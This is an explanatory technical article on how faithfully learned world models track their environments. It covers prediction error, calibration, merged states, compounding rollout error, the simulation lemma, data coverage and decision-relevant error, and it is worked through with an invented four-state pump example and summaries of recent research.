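# How faithfully a learned world model tracks its environment: prediction error, calibration and merged states

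## What does it mean for a world model to match its environment?

A world model is a learned predictor of what an environment will do next, given its present state or its history and, usually, an action. The environment can be almost anything that changes over time, such as a board game, a warehouse with a robot in it, or the atmosphere. Engineers build these models so that a system can try actions in the model before taking them in reality, where trials take time and sometimes break things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design from around 1990 that combined model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

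The term has since broadened. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count six kinds of object that now go by the name, including models of how an environment responds to actions, generators of future video, and engines that produce synthetic training data. Anyone who relies on the predictions of such a model needs them to agree with the environment. But agreement can mean several things, and a model can do well by one meaning and badly by another.

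### A pump with four states

A small invented example is enough to define the terms. A pump is always in one of four conditions: sound, worn bearing, worn seal, or failed. In each period, its operator either runs it or replaces the bearing. The table gives the probability of each condition one period later.

| Action | Condition now | Sound | Worn bearing | Worn seal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
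| Run | Sound | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Run | Worn bearing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Run | Worn seal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Run | Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace bearing | Sound | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace bearing | Worn bearing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace bearing | Worn seal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace bearing | Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pump is the *environment*. Its *state* is its condition, described in enough detail to predict what follows, given future actions. Once the operator knows that the seal is worn, the pump's earlier history doesn't improve the prediction. Running and replacing are the *actions*, and each number in the table is a *transition probability*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "run until the bearing wears, then replace it". A *reward* is a number that scores what happens in one period, such as the income from pumped water minus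 the price of any new bearing. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards from that state, with later rewards discounted.

The standard notation is compact. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, work with a *controlled Markov process*. It has three parts: the possible states S, the available actions A, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ from state s under action a. Adding a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 turns this into a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning. If π is a policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive periods, the value of s under π is

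V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and following π.

P is called the transition function, and a world model is a second function of the same kind, P̂(s′ | s, a), learned from data. Richens and colleagues require it to stay within some error ε of the real one, so that |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. Predicting one step is enough in this setting because chaining one-step predictions gives the longer future under any policy. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves "trajectory" for a sequence produced by the real environment and "rollout" for one generated by a model, which is useful because the two look alike when written down.

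For a given state and action, P̂ and P are each a list of probabilities. The usual measure of how much they differ is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Suppose a worn pump will either fail or survive its next run, with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.3 and 0.7. Each probability is off by 0.1, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. This is the amount of probability that the model gives to failure but that belongs to survival. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the model's largest error in the probability of any event, so no probability computed from this one prediction is off by more than 0.1.

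Operators seldom see the state itself, only *observations* that may leave part of it out. Suppose an inspection reports a pump only as "sound", "worn" or "failed". A pump that was sound last period and now shows "worn" is equally likely to have a bad bearing or a bad seal, so a new bearing will fix it with probability 0.45. If the operator fits one and the pump still shows "worn", the seal is probably the bad part, and the chance that another new bearing helps drops to about 0.08. The observation is the same both times, but the *history*, the record of past observations and actions, has changed. Under partial observation, a model therefore has to predict from the history. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a model as a probability for the next observation given the history and the current action.

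### Explicit and implicit models

Some systems contain a world model as a component that a user can run by itself. Oh calls these explicit. They differ mostly in what they predict. Genie 3 generates an explorable scene frame by frame in response to a user's actions, while Dreamer compresses images into compact internal ("latent") states and trains its policy on imagined sequences of these states. GraphCast forecasts the weather by stepping hundreds of atmospheric variables forward in time. It takes no actions as input, so the Shanghai team classes it as a scientific simulator but not as a world model for an agent.

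An implicit world model has to be inferred from a system's outputs, internal activity or behaviour, because it is not a separate component. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, includes in this group language models and the vision-language-action models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Such systems could plausibly learn dynamics without being explicitly trained to. Zhu points out that a network that learns to continue records of alternating observations and actions must predict the next action at some places and the consequence of an action at others, so one training objective covers both a policy and a world model. But Zhu adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. For agents that are good at reaching goals, Richens and colleagues prove that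 one can recover a model from behaviour alone.

A world model needs more than a representation of the current state. Researchers have found game positions and geographical coordinates in the internal activity of language models by training small "probe" classifiers on it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the same models are often reactive rather than predictive, and fragile when the structure of a task changes. A vibration sensor that correctly reports "worn bearing" represents the pump's state but contains no information about what fitting a new bearing would do. Richens and colleagues exclude such representations from their definition for this reason. The Shanghai team would reserve the term "world model" for systems that hold a state, model its transitions and produce testable predictions.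 That restriction seems right here too, since faithfulness can't be scored without predictions.

### What a match is relative to

How well a model matches its environment depends on several choices, beginning with what the description of the state includes. The table above leaves out the pump's paint and the temperature of the room, but that isn't an error. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a model predicting whether a drawer will open can ignore the texture of the wood but must track whether the latch is closed. A model meant to answer questions about the drawer's appearance would need the texture as well. Yu and colleagues go further and hold that fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions, that is, the decisions the model is supposed to inform.

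The permitted actions matter just as much. Suppose someone trains a passive predictor, one that ignores actions, on the logs of operators who replace a worn bearing half the time and run the pump the other half. For a worn bearing, it will learn a 0.45 chance of "sound" next period and a 0.10 chance of "failed". These figures are correct averages over what those operators did, but they are wrong for each action taken separately, since the chances of "sound" and "failed" are 0 and 0.2 for running the pump and 0.9 and 0 for replacing the bearing.

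Recording the actions helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the log describes a pump only as "worn", and experienced operators replace a bearing only when they hear it rattle, which they never write down. Replacing the bearing then succeeds 90% of the time in the log, but only 45% of the time for a worn pump picked at random, if bearings and seals are equally likely to be at fault. According to Yu and colleagues, logged data reveal the effect of an action if no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and if the data contain that action. They doubt that many current systems meet these conditions. Models trained on video of people, for instance, have to infer the actions from the images.

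A model's measured error also depends on the distribution of situations in the test. Suppose a model is exact for sound pumps but was trained on data with no breakdowns. It gives a worn pump under "run" a 0.8 chance of staying as it is, a 0.2 chance of switching to the other kind of wear and no chance of failing. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0 for sound pumps and 0.2 for worn ones. On a fleet where 95% of pumps are sound, its average error is 0.01, which looks excellent, but the same model has an average error of 0.10 on a fleet where half are worn.

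A short time horizon can hide the same fault. This model predicts the next period perfectly when the pump starts out sound. The true chance that the pump has failed is 0.02 after two runs and about 0.41 after ten, but the model puts both at zero. Over a long horizon, it also matters what the model receives as input along the way. Yu and colleagues distinguish open-loop evaluation, where the model predicts from a real history, from closed-loop evaluation, where a policy acts on histories the model has generated. They report that many world models perform well in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

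### The environment alone, or the environment with its agent

So far, the target has been the environment under any choice of action. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that this is one of three possible targets. A model can capture how observations depend on actions (the environment), how actions depend on observations (the agent), or the stream of actions and observations that the two produce together (the joint system).

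A model of an environment can need far more states than a model of that environment coupled to a particular controller. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment is a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin, another leaves it as it is, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of which side is up. If the agent leaves the coin alone for a long time, it collects many readings, each of which shifts the odds a little. A model that must handle every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of confidence that the readings could produce. If the coin is instead coupled to a controller that tosses it, leaves it for one or two steps and then tosses it again, evidence accumulates only until the next toss, and five states describe the joint system exactly. Baltieri and colleagues also construct a model of the environment restricted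 to the actions that this controller takes. It has six states, five of them ordinary and one a sink that absorbs every query about an action the controller would not have taken at that moment.

A compact model learned from one agent's experience may perfectly model the joint system of agent and environment, yet give no information about actions the agent didn't take. For example, if a pump operator never replaces bearings, a model of the joint system could treat two kinds of wear as one condition and still forecast every breakdown correctly. A model used to choose between actions needs to match the environment itself, because choosing requires predicting the results of actions that the current policy would not take.

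### Three comparisons and their ground truth

*Prediction error*, the distance between P̂ and P, is the most direct comparison. Measuring it requires *ground truth*, the environment's real outcomes or known rules. In a board game, or for the pump, the rules are written down, so one can calculate the distance. With a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly, one can estimate the probabilities instead. A thousand runs from "worn seal" would estimate the 0.2 chance of failure with a standard error of about 0.013. Recorded outcomes are weaker evidence, since a log records only whether a particular pump failed, not its chance of failing. In the physical world they are often the only evidence available because, as Zhu notes, many real situations cannot return to identical starting conditions.

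*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it gave a 20% chance of failure end in failure. Checking this requires outcomes, because the forecasts alone can't show whether they are too confident. Recorded outcomes are enough if there are many of them, since the check concerns groups of cases and needs no repeated runs from one state. A calibrated model can still give the wrong probability in every case. In a fleet where half the running pumps are sound and have no chance of failing next period, and half are worn and have a 20% chance, a model that gives every pump a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but wrong about each one.

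The last comparison is whether the model has *merged states*, meaning that it treats different states of the environment as one. Some merging is harmless. A model with a single "worn" condition for a bad bearing and a bad seal still predicts failure correctly under "run", because both faults lead to failure with probability 0.2. Under "replace bearing", the same model has to give one answer for both faults, but the correct answer is 0.9 for a bad bearing and 0 for a bad seal. If the two faults are equally common, the best calibrated answer is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.45 every time.

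A test of prediction error can miss merged states entirely if it compares the model's predictions only with the model's own states. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, which predicts its own next state perfectly but is useless. Finding such faults requires ground truth about which situations differ. If the environment's rules are known, they provide this directly. With a resettable simulator, one can put the environment in two situations that the model treats as the same, apply the same actions to both, and check whether the outcomes differ. A log can reveal the difference only if it contains an action that separates the two situations. If that action is replacing a bearing, the records of an operator who never replaced one are not enough.

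## How is prediction error measured, and how does it grow?

Researchers measure a world model's prediction error over one step or many. *One-step error* is the gap between the predicted and the real next state when the model starts from the real current state. *Rollout error* is the gap after several steps in which the model receives only the actions and its own earlier predictions.

A one-step test gives the model the real state before every prediction, a practice known as teacher forcing. The test is easy to run because each step in a log of states and actions supplies a test case. But it covers only situations that occurred in the real environment. In a rollout, the model bases its second prediction on its first, which may differ slightly from every state in the log or even be impossible.

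Rollouts are harder to score fairly because, when chance plays a part, a recorded trajectory is only one of many that could have happened. If a real pump and one simulated by a perfect model both start sound and run for 20 periods, they end in the same condition only about 61% of the time. A test that compares single outcomes would therefore give the perfect model an error rate of about 39%. A fair test compares the distribution of end states over many rollouts with the environment's distribution.

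*MEND* (2026) is a method for finding and repairing hallucinations, which are plausible-looking predictions that depart from the real dynamics. Under its looser standard, a rollout passes if every predicted state falls within a set of acceptable states for its step. This allows for randomness but ignores how often each outcome occurs, so a model that always predicted the rarest acceptable outcome would also pass.

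### Choosing a distance

Many models output a single predicted state, which is usually scored by squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may itself be impossible. Suppose a ball will land at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 1, while predicting +1 gives 2, because that guess is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. In video, this averaging appears as blur. A small fault, such as a misplaced ball that covers a few pixels, also hardly changes the squared error over a whole image. *MEND* finds that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow.

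Log-likelihood, which suits models that output probabilities, is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It needs only outcomes, so it can be computed from ordinary logs. As with other scoring rules used to check calibration, the true probabilities get the best expected score. A model's expected shortfall from that score is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, such as a worn pump failing, its penalty is infinite, however good its other predictions were. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLVR-World* that training for log-likelihood often fails to optimise what users want from a world model, such as accurate transitions or good image quality.

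Total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place, does not depend on how far off the predictions are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) illustrate this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with an environment that adds or subtracts a number c₁ at random and a model that adds or subtracts c₂. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 1.01, then from a known starting point the model never predicts a next position that can occur. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Both values would be the same if c₂ were 50.

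The *Wasserstein distance* does reflect how close the model came. It is the smallest average distance you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which here is |c₁ − c₂|, or 0.01. This requires a meaningful distance between states. Positions and temperatures have one, but it isn't obvious how far a worn bearing is from a worn seal, so total variation is the more natural choice for the pump. Physical distance can also mislead, because a difference of one millimetre can decide whether a ball has crossed the goal line and scored.

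### How error accumulates over a rollout

When error is measured in total variation, a short argument bounds its growth. Let e be the model's largest one-step error over all states and actions. Suppose the model and the environment start in the same state and the same policy chooses the actions in both. Let d(h) be the total variation distance between their state distributions after h steps, so d(0) = 0.

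The next step can be split in two. First, apply the model's transition probabilities to both distributions. A single rule applied to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the distance is still at most d(h). Then, for the real distribution, replace the model's rule with the environment's. For each starting state, this moves at most a share e of the probability. Therefore

d(h + 1) ≤ d(h) + e, and after H steps d(H) ≤ He.

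Since a total variation distance can't exceed 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states the bound as the smaller of 1 and He.

A model of the pump might put the chance of staying sound at 0.92 instead of 0.90 and the chance of each kind of wear at 0.04 instead of 0.05, but be otherwise exact. Its one-step error is then 0.02. After 20 runs, it puts the chance that the pump is still sound at 0.92²⁰ = 0.189, while the true chance is 0.90²⁰ = 0.122. The total variation distance over all four conditions is about 0.075, well below the bound of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

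The bound is this loose because it allows for a new error of 0.02 at every step, with no cancellation. The pump model is wrong only about sound pumps, and fewer of them remain over time. In both the model and reality, every pump eventually fails, so the distance peaks at about 0.086 after 11 runs and drops below 0.001 after 100, when Hε is already well above 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get a better general bound by tracking the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − e of the existing overlap, so

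d(H) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

For the pump, this gives 0.33. The two bounds are nearly equal when He is small, but this one approaches 1 gradually and never exceeds it.

Neither bound helps much with a continuous, deterministic environment. Any miss there, however slight, has a total variation distance of 1, so the bound is already at its maximum after one step. Asadi and colleagues therefore derive a version for Wasserstein distance. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most Δ everywhere. The result also depends on the *Lipschitz constant* K, a limit on how much one step can stretch the distance between two states. If K is 2, for example, two states that start a millimetre apart can be at most two millimetres apart after one step. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds at most Δ, so the error after n steps is at most

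Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

K can be either the environment's constant or the model's, so one can use the smaller. With Δ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.088 for K = 0.9, 0.2 for K = 1 and 1.87 for K = 1.2. When K is below 1, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds Δ/(1 − K). When K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the transitions are deterministic and linear, so tightening it requires further assumptions. A model with a one-step error of 0.01 can therefore remain usable indefinitely or be useless after 20 steps, depending on K.

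Another way to limit compounding error is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) describes a model that takes the current state and a sequence of h actions and directly predicts the state after the last action. Because the model doesn't predict the intermediate states, it has no intermediate errors to compound. However, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with h, so any log will contain only a small share of them.

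### From wrong predictions to wrong values

People often use a world model to estimate the value of a policy. The *simulation lemma* limits how far that estimate can miss. Its original form is due to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who needed it to analyse how an agent should explore. Suppose real rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the model's reward error is at most e_R and its one-step total variation error is at most e. For any policy and any starting state, the lemma gives

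|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ e R_max/(1 − γ)²,

where V is the true value, V̂ is the value computed in the model and γ is the discount factor.

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Write R and P for the reward and transition probabilities under the policy, with hats for the model's versions. Subtracting the model's equation from the real one, then adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

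V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. The first bracket is at most e_R in size. In the next term, the model has misplaced at most a share e of the probability. True values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so moving that share can change the average by at most e R_max/(1 − γ). The last term is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. Putting these together,

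D ≤ e_R + γ e R_max/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 periods when γ is 0.99. An error in the reward contributes at most e_R to the total error in each of those periods. An error in the transitions can put the model in the wrong state for the rest of the horizon. Because this can happen in every period, the total error can grow with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are the milder problem.

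With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001, e_R = 0 and R_max = 1, the lemma allows a value error of 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. A one-step error of a tenth of a percent can thus produce a value error of almost a tenth of the range. The table compares the lemma's bound with the one Lobel and Parr derive from the overlap argument.

| One-step error e | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
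| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

Once e is larger than about 1 − γ, the lemma's error bound exceeds the whole range of possible values, so it is uninformative. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion in the proof, which adds another e of misplaced probability at each step until the total exceeds 1. They prove that their own bound can't be improved in general, using an environment that stays in a rewarding state forever and a model that moves from that state, with probability e per step, to one with no reward.

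Most environments produce smaller value errors than this. Suppose the pump earns 1 in every period until it fails, and the operator always runs it. With γ = 0.99, a sound pump is worth 13.5 and a worn one 4.8. Under the model with 0.92 in place of 0.90, a sound pump is worth 15.5. The value error is 1.9, compared with 66.4 and 198 in the last row of the table.

An exact form of the lemma explains the difference. In a 2026 lecture for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the value error as the one-step error multiplied by the true values, then summed with discounting over the states that the model's own rollouts visit. In the pump, the misplaced probability of 0.02 moves between states whose values differ by 8.7, rather than the 100 assumed in the lemma. The simulated pump also stays sound for only about 11 discounted periods out of 100.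 The value error is therefore 0.99 × 0.02 × 8.7 × 11.2, or about 1.9. If the model had confused only the two kinds of wear, which have equal value under this policy, its value error would have been zero.

### Coverage

The lemma requires the error bound e to hold for every state and action, which logged data cannot establish. The survey gives a second version that uses the model's average error on the training distribution instead of this worst case. It also adds a term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data. This term accounts for poor *coverage*, meaning that the training data poorly represent the states and actions the model is used on.

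Sparse data make estimates less accurate, even when the model simply counts outcomes. Suppose a log contains 1,000 runs, 950 from a sound pump and 50 from a worn one. The standard error is about 0.01 for the sound pump's chance of staying sound, but nearly 0.06 for the worn pump's chance of failing. If only five of the runs are from worn pumps, there is about a one in three chance that the log contains no failures, and a model based on counts would then estimate the probability of failure as zero. Neural networks have a further problem because training minimises an average over the data. A region that supplies 0.1% of the examples has little influence on the result, and the network fills gaps by extrapolating from more common examples. If a rollout drifts into such a gap, its later predictions build on those extrapolations.

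Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied the link between coverage and error on a large scale. They assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video), with every action and reward recorded, from 210 simulated control tasks that range from robot arms to Atari games. The simulators remain available for new tests. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. The model's encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the history and the action, and a decoder turns that prediction into an image.

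They describe three kinds of failure, each tied to a stage of this process:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model has predicted anything. An unfamiliar maze, for example, may come back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action, as with the passive pump model trained on operators' logs. Hansen and Wang detect it by shuffling the actions among test cases. If the one-step error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
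- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, a rollout arrives at something physically implausible, such as a Pong ball that returns to play after a point. For scoring, they call a rollout divergent if its images are no closer to the truth than a copy of the last real frame.

Hansen and Wang's three detectors need no labels and no extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the latent state has moved. The model produces each prediction by refining random noise in several passes, and the second detector measures how much the estimate still changes in the later passes. The third repeats the prediction from different noise and measures how much the results disagree. Busy scenes inflate all three scores, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the amount of motion in the scene.

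On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each detector's scores had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality, so high scores went with poor rollouts. The probability that a detector would rank a failing case above a sound one was 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for divergence, where 0.5 is chance.

Although these figures are high, the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 for divergence and 0.80 for ignored actions. In a nearly still scene, it is hard to improve on a copy of the last frame, and dividing by a small amount of motion also raises the detector's score. Part of the agreement may therefore come from how Hansen and Wang define quality and scale the detectors. The evidence for the detectors is stronger for ignored actions, where motion alone does clearly worse.

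The paper concludes that hallucination is inherently a coverage problem, but its direct measures of coverage predict failure less well than the detectors do. Distance from the nearest training examples scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for divergence, and the number of training frames per task scored 0.60 and 0.53. The interventions are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. In the original data, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, which means about 18% less squared error. When only the encoder and decoder received the balanced sample, with the same amount of further training, the gain was 0.42 decibels.

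The effect is larger on the ten unseen tasks. Before any training on them, the model's rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than a frozen frame. Training on 50 trajectories of random actions per task made them 2.7 decibels better than the frozen frame, and training on 50 trajectories of human play made them 3.9 decibels better. But when only the dynamics model was trained on the random actions, with the encoder and decoder fixed, the rollouts were still 11 decibels worse. Most of the failure on unfamiliar tasks therefore came from the encoder and decoder, which a score for the whole rollout would not have revealed. These results come from one fairly small model in simulation, and the paper leaves open whether they carry over to much larger models or to real robots.

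### Rollouts that do not respond to friction

Coverage may not account for every long-horizon failure. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that world models tend to continue motion from positions and speeds without reproducing the forces behind it. Their proposed measure, imagined Kinematic-Consistency Error (iKCE), is the squared distance between each predicted state and a simple extrapolation from the previous one, here at constant velocity, averaged over the rollout. iKCE doesn't measure accuracy, because it never compares the rollout with the real outcome, and a model that only extrapolated in this way would score zero.

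iKCE can test whether rollouts respond to a change in physical conditions. Schäfer and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated two-legged walker, then varied the friction of the ground from 0.1 to 1.7 times normal. At low friction, the gait failed and the policy's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. In the real simulator, iKCE rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.22 on logarithmic scales (95% interval −0.30 to −0.14). In the model's rollouts, iKCE stayed flat, with a slope of −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08). Two further training runs gave the same result. The model did respond to noise added to the joint positions, so the measure could detect a change.

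The model had seen only normal friction in training, so its flat rollouts could still reflect poor coverage of other friction levels. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model with friction drawn at random from the whole range, and its rollouts were also flat. This suggests that coverage isn't the full explanation, but the evidence isn't decisive. The second model received only five observations before each rollout, spanning an eighth of a second and less than one stride, which may be too little to infer the friction. The difference between the model's slope and the simulator's was also too small to be statistically clear in this version of the test.

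The paper's title overstates these results. At normal friction, the model's iKCE was 30 to 180 times the simulator's, depending on rollout length, so the model's imagined motion was further from simple extrapolation than the simulator's motion was. In the experiment, which covered one walker and one family of models, the model's rollouts didn't respond to friction. The length of the test also mattered, because the effect of friction in the simulator was undetectable over 32 steps and became clear only over 64.

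### Drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent working on a long task must also track a changing state, such as which files it has edited or which orders it has cancelled. Its errors are harder to measure because its picture of the state is implicit. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), a paper prepared for a 2027 conference, reconstructs the state that an agent's log implies and compares it with the state recorded by the benchmark. It reports that errors cluster in time and that agents often continue to take valid actions after their picture of the task has become wrong. If errors come in bursts, more long runs will be free of error than if the same number of errors were spread out evenly. But a fixed program infers the agent's state from the log, and any mistake by that program is counted as the agent's. These mistakes could also cluster, for instance where a log is hard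 to interpret, so the result is suggestive at most.

*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by testing language models in gridworlds, chess games and computer-terminal tasks where the true state is fully known. It scores the models' claims about that state. Frontier models make few errors about what they can observe directly, but have trouble tracking a state over many steps. This pattern is consistent with accumulating error, although the test scores only what a model states and may miss information it represents internally.

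## Does lower prediction error lead to better decisions?

A model with no prediction error supports the best possible decisions, and by the simulation lemma, a model with tiny errors everywhere supports nearly the best ones. Most learned models have errors too large for that guarantee to be very useful, so the quality of decisions made with them depends on where the errors occur as well as how large they are.

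In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) separated prediction error from decision quality by building models in which they could choose where the errors occurred. Their environment is an 8-by-8 grid with a wall across it. An agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the one door in the wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions that never affect the reward or the first six: a colour that stays fixed for the whole episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

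Wang and colleagues built 48 of their 55 models by taking the environment's true rules and adding noise to each predicted state, with one noise level for the relevant numbers and another for the irrelevant ones. The other seven were small neural networks trained on logged data. The planner simulates every possible sequence of a few actions and scores the predicted end states. In the real environment, it takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence and then plans again.

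Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only on the irrelevant numbers and reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a model with no added noise. The second had most of its error on the relevant numbers and reached the goal in 37%. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

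The second measure is *decision-relevant prediction error* (DRPE), the average over test rollouts of

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)².

Here ŝₜⱼ is the model's prediction for the j-th number after t steps, sₜⱼ is its real value, H is the length of the rollout (ten steps) and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Setting all twelve weights equal gives the total error. DRPE gives the irrelevant numbers a weight of zero and weights each of the others by how much the best achievable value changes when only that number changes. Giving all six relevant numbers the same weight worked just as well.

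The planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others cannot affect its choices. Small errors in the relevant numbers also did no harm, which is more informative. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest cell, and success stayed at 97% until the noise exceeded a tenth of a cell per step. At a fifth of a cell, success was 85%. The same noise did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, because it builds up along the simulated path.

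DRPE did much worse on the seven trained networks. Both DRPE and total error correlated positively with success (+0.43), the opposite of what a useful error measure should do, although seven models are too few to conclude much. The network with the lowest relevant error (0.011) had learned to predict only the relevant numbers. It succeeded in 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. The network with the highest relevant error (0.383) succeeded in 70%.

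Another network was trained only on random moves, which rarely included picking up a key. Its average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" number, below the 0.5 needed to open the door in the simulation. It never reached the goal. An average over many states, weighted or not, can hide an error at the one rare event the task depends on.

Computing DRPE also requires knowing which numbers are relevant, which Wang and colleagues knew because they had designed the environment. When they estimated the weights from a learned model instead, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers and the correlation with success fell to −0.24, no better than total error. Even adding the fixed colour to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

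Which prediction errors affect decisions also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded in 82% of episodes, while one with equal noise on the flipping bit succeeded in 97%, although its total error was higher (0.333 versus 0.310). In the original task, both had succeeded in 97%.

### Models that only need to get values right

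One response is to train a model for its use from the start. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model must preserve. To find the value of a policy π, a planner typically starts with a guess v for the value of every state and repeatedly improves it with the *Bellman update*:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

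where π chooses the action a, and s′ is the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if it gives the same result as the environment for every combination of the two. The model may get anything else wrong.

In the earlier example, where the pump always runs and earns 1 per period until it fails, both kinds of wear had the same value. Suppose a model confuses the two when the pump runs. It predicts that a worn bearing stays a worn bearing with probability 0.2 (in reality 0.6) and becomes a worn seal with probability 0.6 (in reality 0.2), and it makes the corresponding error for a worn seal. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.4 for any worn pump, but its values for this policy are exactly right.

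The same model overestimates the value of a sound pump under a different policy. Suppose the operator replaces worn bearings and otherwise runs the pump, and the pump earns nothing during a replacement. A sound pump is then worth 31.0 in reality but 44.6 in the model, because in the model worn seals often turn into worn bearings, which the operator can replace. Changing the reward can also reveal the model's error. If a worn seal leaked and led to a fine each period, the two kinds of wear would have different values even if the operator always ran the pump.

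Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow as one adds policies and functions. If all policies and functions are included, only a perfect model remains, provided the learner's class of models contains one. For the pump with known rewards, two policies (always run and always replace) and four linearly independent functions are enough to determine every transition probability. Value equivalence therefore lets a model leave out detail only when its intended use is narrow.

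Lower prediction error may not lead to better decisions when a model has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that maximum-likelihood training, the usual way to fit transition probabilities, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the learner's model class contains one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical training may model irrelevant aspects of the environment because it ignores how the model will be used.

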